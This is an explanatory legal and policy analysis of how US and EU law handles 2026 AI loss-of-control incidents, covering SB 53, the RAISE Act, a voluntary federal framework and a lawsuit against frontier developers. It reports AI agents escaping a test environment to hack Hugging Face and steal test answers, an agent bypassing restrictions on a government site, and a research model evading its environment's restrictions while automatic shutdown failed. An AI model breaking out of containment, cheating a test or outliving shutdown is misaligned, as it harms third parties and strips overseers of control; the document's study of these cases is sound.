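In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents (copies of a model working on their own) took part in the attack.

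Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, KQED reported. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the local police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice related behaviour since late May.

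The hacking statute fits such a case poorly because it generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack anyone. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but only because OpenAI had disclosed its involvement.

Another OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and the authorities did not learn of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. Anthropic has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

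| Test of the older laws | Attack using a model | Model used only inside a company | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Clear for the attacker, doubtful for the developer | General laws such as negligence | Negligence law, but hacking law is doubtful without intent |
| Fit | Few duties for the developer before harm | No duty to test for catastrophic risks | Mostly compensation after harm |
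| Visibility | Fair for large American developers, through voluntary tests | Poor, because outsiders see nothing | Poor, because the victim may notice first |
| Enforcement capacity | Good once police identify the attacker | No agency has a clear mandate | Emergency powers that nobody has tried |

Federal policy still relies on these laws and on voluntary cooperation for all three dangers. If officials judged this adequate, their judgment would show six of the eight warning signs. They have not identified a duty that would control the harm, they get no regular data, and they depend on companies to police themselves. Public bodies also disagree about who should be in charge, and the Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The last two signs are that many duties begin only when a company releases or exports a model, and that experts have warned of mass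 deaths.

In the fifteen earlier cases, three of these signs (the missing duty, self-policing and official disagreement) appeared only among the failures. Fifteen cases are too few to predict an outcome, but the pattern is a good reason not to assume that existing law is enough.

### Who had to be told in September

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand.

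OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

No older law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. Hacking law does not require a company to report itself, and sending questions to a chatbot does not obviously count as breaking in. State data-breach laws require a business to notify people when an intruder obtains their personal information, and nothing suggests that this happened. Biden's reporting order might have covered the failed security measures, but it was no longer in force.

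California's newer frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. In a commentary on the July attack, LawAI found that three of the law's four incident categories did not apply. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubted that the attack met all these conditions. A state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

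If breaking into another company did not count, contacting a chatbot probably didn't either, unless the model had also deceived OpenAI's monitors. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The EU's rules generally define a serious incident by serious harm, and it is unclear whether they covered a research model that OpenAI had not released. The public learned what had happened because OpenAI published a report. OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents four days before this one and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

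### What the new statutes added

Lawmakers had already decided that the old laws were not enough. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law that Illinois has since passed, which also requires outside evaluations, according to CSIS. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

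The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A year later the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used internally | Covered, but key terms are vague | Covered, but key terms are vague | Probably covered, except for some research |
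| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| How officials learn which companies are covered | No register | Companies must register | Companies must notify the Commission |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53 improves on the older laws by letting employees report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken another law. It also requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, as the law firm O'Melveny explains.

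But Kwon and Casper found that the state laws leave much of what happens inside a company hidden. Companies normally send these assessments every three months, but an internal model can change daily. Neither state law defines which changes require an update. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

It may also be unclear who inside a company has to act. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined the governance of a typical frontier developer using companies' published safety plans and other public sources. These documents did not say who was responsible for writing risk summaries, pausing a model or reporting an incident. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders cannot check.

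SB 53 is also mostly about disclosure. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standard, according to a California Assembly analysis. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require a company that finds a serious risk to reduce it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stronger bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the July attack, Wiener said the veto had been a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

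A new law can fit a technology as badly as an old law. A reporting duty should warn officials before a disaster, but most of SB 53's incident categories apply only after someone has been hurt, which an amendment could easily fix. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the law as a first step towards better evidence and says the state still needs to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

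### A voluntary framework, or a licence

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government early access to new frontier models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's two best models. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but did not publish it.

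*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release.

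The administration can correctly reply that no law penalises a company for releasing a model without taking part, as the order states, and that OpenAI agreed to the delay. But OpenAI had just watched Anthropic withdraw two models from the public because of a government order, so it had good reason to agree. In practice the arrangement resembles a licence, although a licensing statute would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal.

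Even so, the framework probably helps officials learn what new models can do, because they can test a model for cyberattack skills before its public release. It helps much less with models that a company never plans to release, such as the one that reached the internet in September.

### Reasons for restraint

Companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because a developer whose model caused a disaster would face enormous lawsuits and might lose its customers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and again in September, without a regulator ordering it to. Liability may have contributed, though OpenAI was also facing a Senate investigation and the prospect of stricter laws. But victims can sue only if they know who is responsible, and Hugging Face did not know for several days in July.

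A second worry is that officials will abuse new powers. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. A federal judge has already found that the Pentagon used procurement law to retaliate against Anthropic. But the risk of abuse is also a reason not to stretch old statutes, which may contain few safeguards because Congress never expected officials to use them this way. The think tank still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

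The forecasts of catastrophe may also be wrong. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that no catastrophic loss of control has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. The July attack did limited damage, and critics of engineered organisms in the 1980s feared disasters that did not happen. This uncertainty is a strong objection to an expensive measure such as halting development, but a much weaker one to reporting duties, which cost less and would help officials find out whether the forecasts are right.

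### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

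California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Its wording is broad enough to cover AI companies, and it lets judges order a business to stop a practice. In principle, judges can therefore use it before a disaster happens, which few of the other old laws allow.

The nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property because of what the companies did. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help them, since it let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits must then persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is unfair, although the main harm they fear has not happened and California courts have used several tests of unfairness.

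A judge may also be reluctant to decide the question. California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the state's legislators chose to require disclosure rather than a halt when they passed SB 53. Judge Mehta could compare Google's conduct with decades of antitrust rulings, but a judge would have no comparable body of law for deciding when a training run is too dangerous. The nonprofits might have a better chance of winning a narrower order against a specific practice, such as misleading the public about safety tests.
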